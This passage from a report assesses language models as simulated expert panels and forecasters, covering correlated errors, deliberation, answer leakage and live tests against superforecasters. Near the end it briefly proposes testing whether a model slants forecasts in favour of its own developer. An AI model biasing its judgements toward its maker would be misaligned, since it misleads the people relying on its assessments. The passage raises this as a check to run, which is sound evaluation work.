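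The simulated experts also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true rate only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

### Comparing simulated and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human elicitations with language models. In one, by Murray and colleagues, two groups of experts had estimated how much AI would help criminals to create malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one group (Group A) by 5 percentage points on average, and Claude's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore resemble a human panel about as closely as human panels resemble each other, but that is a low standard in this case, and nobody knows which group was right.

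In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on open-ended numbers, such as how many criminals would take part. Their ransom estimates were also much lower. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied these numbers and started from $165,000, although the question was about how much victims paid when they did pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human medians.

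Being able to rerun the question is an advantage, because reconvening a human panel would have been expensive. But the researchers had human answers to compare with the simulated ones. Without the human answers, the researchers might have missed the mistake because the simulated experts agreed so closely.

The third study concerned melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' median of 120 mm. The simulated panels were least consistent on the most distant forecasts, with the two models' medians for 2300 differing by a factor of 2.6.

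### Why ten simulated experts may be worth little more than one

Repeated answers from a single language model can reach consensus very easily. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, put 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology to three language models, five times each. Every model reached consensus on more questions than the 141 on which 24 human experts had agreed in an earlier study. But asking one model five times is closer to asking one person five times than to asking five people. At the least random setting the researchers used, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so consensus is almost guaranteed.

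Suppose ten simulated experts estimate a probability, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 6.3 points (20/√10). If the errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, *n* simulated experts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For ten simulated experts, this gives:

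| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 points | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 points | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 points | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 19.1 points | 1.1 |

If simulated experts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them would be worth only 1.11 independent experts. The panel would also look far too certain, because its members' estimates would typically differ from their average by only about 6 points, while that average would typically be wrong by 19.

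Adding a different model helps more than adding another copy of the same one. If the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.5, one forecast from each would be worth 1.3 independent experts. That is more than ten copies of a single model would be worth if their errors had a correlation of 0.9.

These correlations are invented, but the results from Scalable Delphi show a similar pattern. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same expert description gave answers 4.8 points apart on different models. After the mediator's feedback, the gap within a model shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Simulated experts who give nearly identical answers must also have nearly identical errors. Organisers could measure the correlation directly by giving the simulated experts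 seed questions and comparing their errors.

Different models can make the same mistake, as the ransom question showed. They learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat its errors and omissions. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* asked five models to list and rank the risks of using AI in lung procedures. It treats the results as hypotheses about what people have written on AI safety, not as evidence of how often harm occurs.

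### Does deliberation improve the forecasts?

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether language models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. It used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, all with answers that became known after the models' training ended. Groups of three first forecast independently, then saw all three forecasts and explanations and revised once. The group's forecast was the median.

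Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of the same model. In some tests all three members received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it. The researchers measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69.

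| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Deliberation improved the mixed groups' scores by 4–5% and didn't help the copies. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not be if the researchers had corrected for four comparisons. Mixing models may have mattered at least as much as deliberation, since the mixed groups scored 0.024 to 0.042 better before they exchanged reasons.

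The experiment could not properly test whether deliberation helps by pooling knowledge, because the background information didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. A single round of revision is also much simpler than a full Delphi exercise.

### Why tests on past events can flatter a model

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is to ask it about past events. But the training data for a 2025 model may include the result of the 2024 US presidential election, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have forecast it. An internet search can also return an article written after the supposed date of the forecast.

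A few leaked answers can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose a system's Brier score without leaked answers is 0.20 and a skilled human's is 0.18. If the system finds the answers to a fifth of the questions and scores 0 on those, its average falls to 0.16 and it appears to be the better forecaster.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system equalled superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. They built a process to detect leaked information and ran a small test on open prediction markets, where the system was competitive with market prices. The live test is better protection against leaks, because searching cannot reveal an outcome that has not happened yet.

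### Live tests against skilled human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers are not yet known when the forecasts are due. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports the first results, in which expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

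By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems were about level with skilled humans on short-range questions:

| Live test | Result |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, January–May 2026 | Professionals slightly ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | An AI system came third |
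| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | AI systems came first, second and fifth |

The ForecastBench comparison is indirect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

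Metaculus ran a more direct test, in which humans and AI systems answered the same 99 questions. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Teams of two to ten bots beat the best single bot, but teams of 30 or more did worse than the small teams.

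AI systems then won the summer Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. It also attributes interest in these systems partly to their price and speed: a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

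### How much comes from the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, which already contains other people's judgement. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by simply submitting that price. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
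|---|---|
| Basic AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic AI models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to do better, and their advantage could be luck once the analysis accounts for how many entries were tested.

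A panel assessing a newly noticed danger usually has no market price to start from, and without one the basic models were little better than a coin toss. Those models lacked the search tools that the best systems use, so the comparison doesn't show how the best systems would do without a price. ForecastBench could test this by withholding the price for some of their forecasts.

### From short questions to emerging risks

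The Metaculus questions resolve within a few months, and many concern familiar events such as company sales, unlike the developments that horizon scans look for. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance, with sensible reasons about the number of viruses and how hard it is to get people to use a preventive spray. The explanation is useful, but nobody will be able to check the probability for years.

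Risk panels also need conditional forecasts like those in the biosecurity survey. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer models may have improved, and the institute is preparing another test. It is also using the strategy game Freeciv to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can replay the same game many times with one decision changed, which they can't do with a real policy.

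Corrections to language models' forecasts are also harder to check for rare events. Alur and colleagues found that the models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, for example 60% when 85% would be right. The researchers correct for this by pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A correction that turns 60% into 67% by multiplying the log-odds also turns 2% into about 0.1%, which would cut the estimated risk of a catastrophe to about a seventeenth. Researchers can check whether the correction works on ordinary questions, but catastrophes have too few past cases to show whether such a cut is justified.

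### Checking forecasts of AI's own progress

AI systems that forecast other subjects well may still misjudge AI. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. Telling a model to assume fast progress does not solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say the model just raises its estimates for every AI-related question without working out what fast progress would imply.

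Researchers could test this method now, using a model whose training ended before 2025 and disconnecting it from the internet. They would first have to check that the model had no information about later events. They could then give it the AI Digest survey's questions with the scores known at the time, and compare its forecasts with the survey's median, a simple trend line and the actual results. A good result would support the method, though a newer model might behave differently.

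Current models need to be tested on forecasts made before the results are known. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers a template. It compares probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies' systems, and includes the systems' reasons. Organisers could do the same for AI capabilities, with deadlines three months, one year and three years ahead, to see how quickly accuracy falls over longer periods. They could also change the company's name in some questions to check whether a model favours its own developer.

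If the questions all depend on the same advance, a model's scores on them would amount to little more than one test, as with the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. A model could also score well during a year of rapid progress simply because it tends to give high forecasts. Researchers would need results from both fast and slow periods to distinguish that tendency from skill.

Researchers could test a model's judgement of harm by having it forecast measurable steps towards that harm. For example, before the next laboratory trial with novices, language models, superforecasters and virologists could all predict the success rates of both groups in the trial. The results would show within weeks whether the models had avoided the human forecasters' mistake of expecting far too many novices to succeed.
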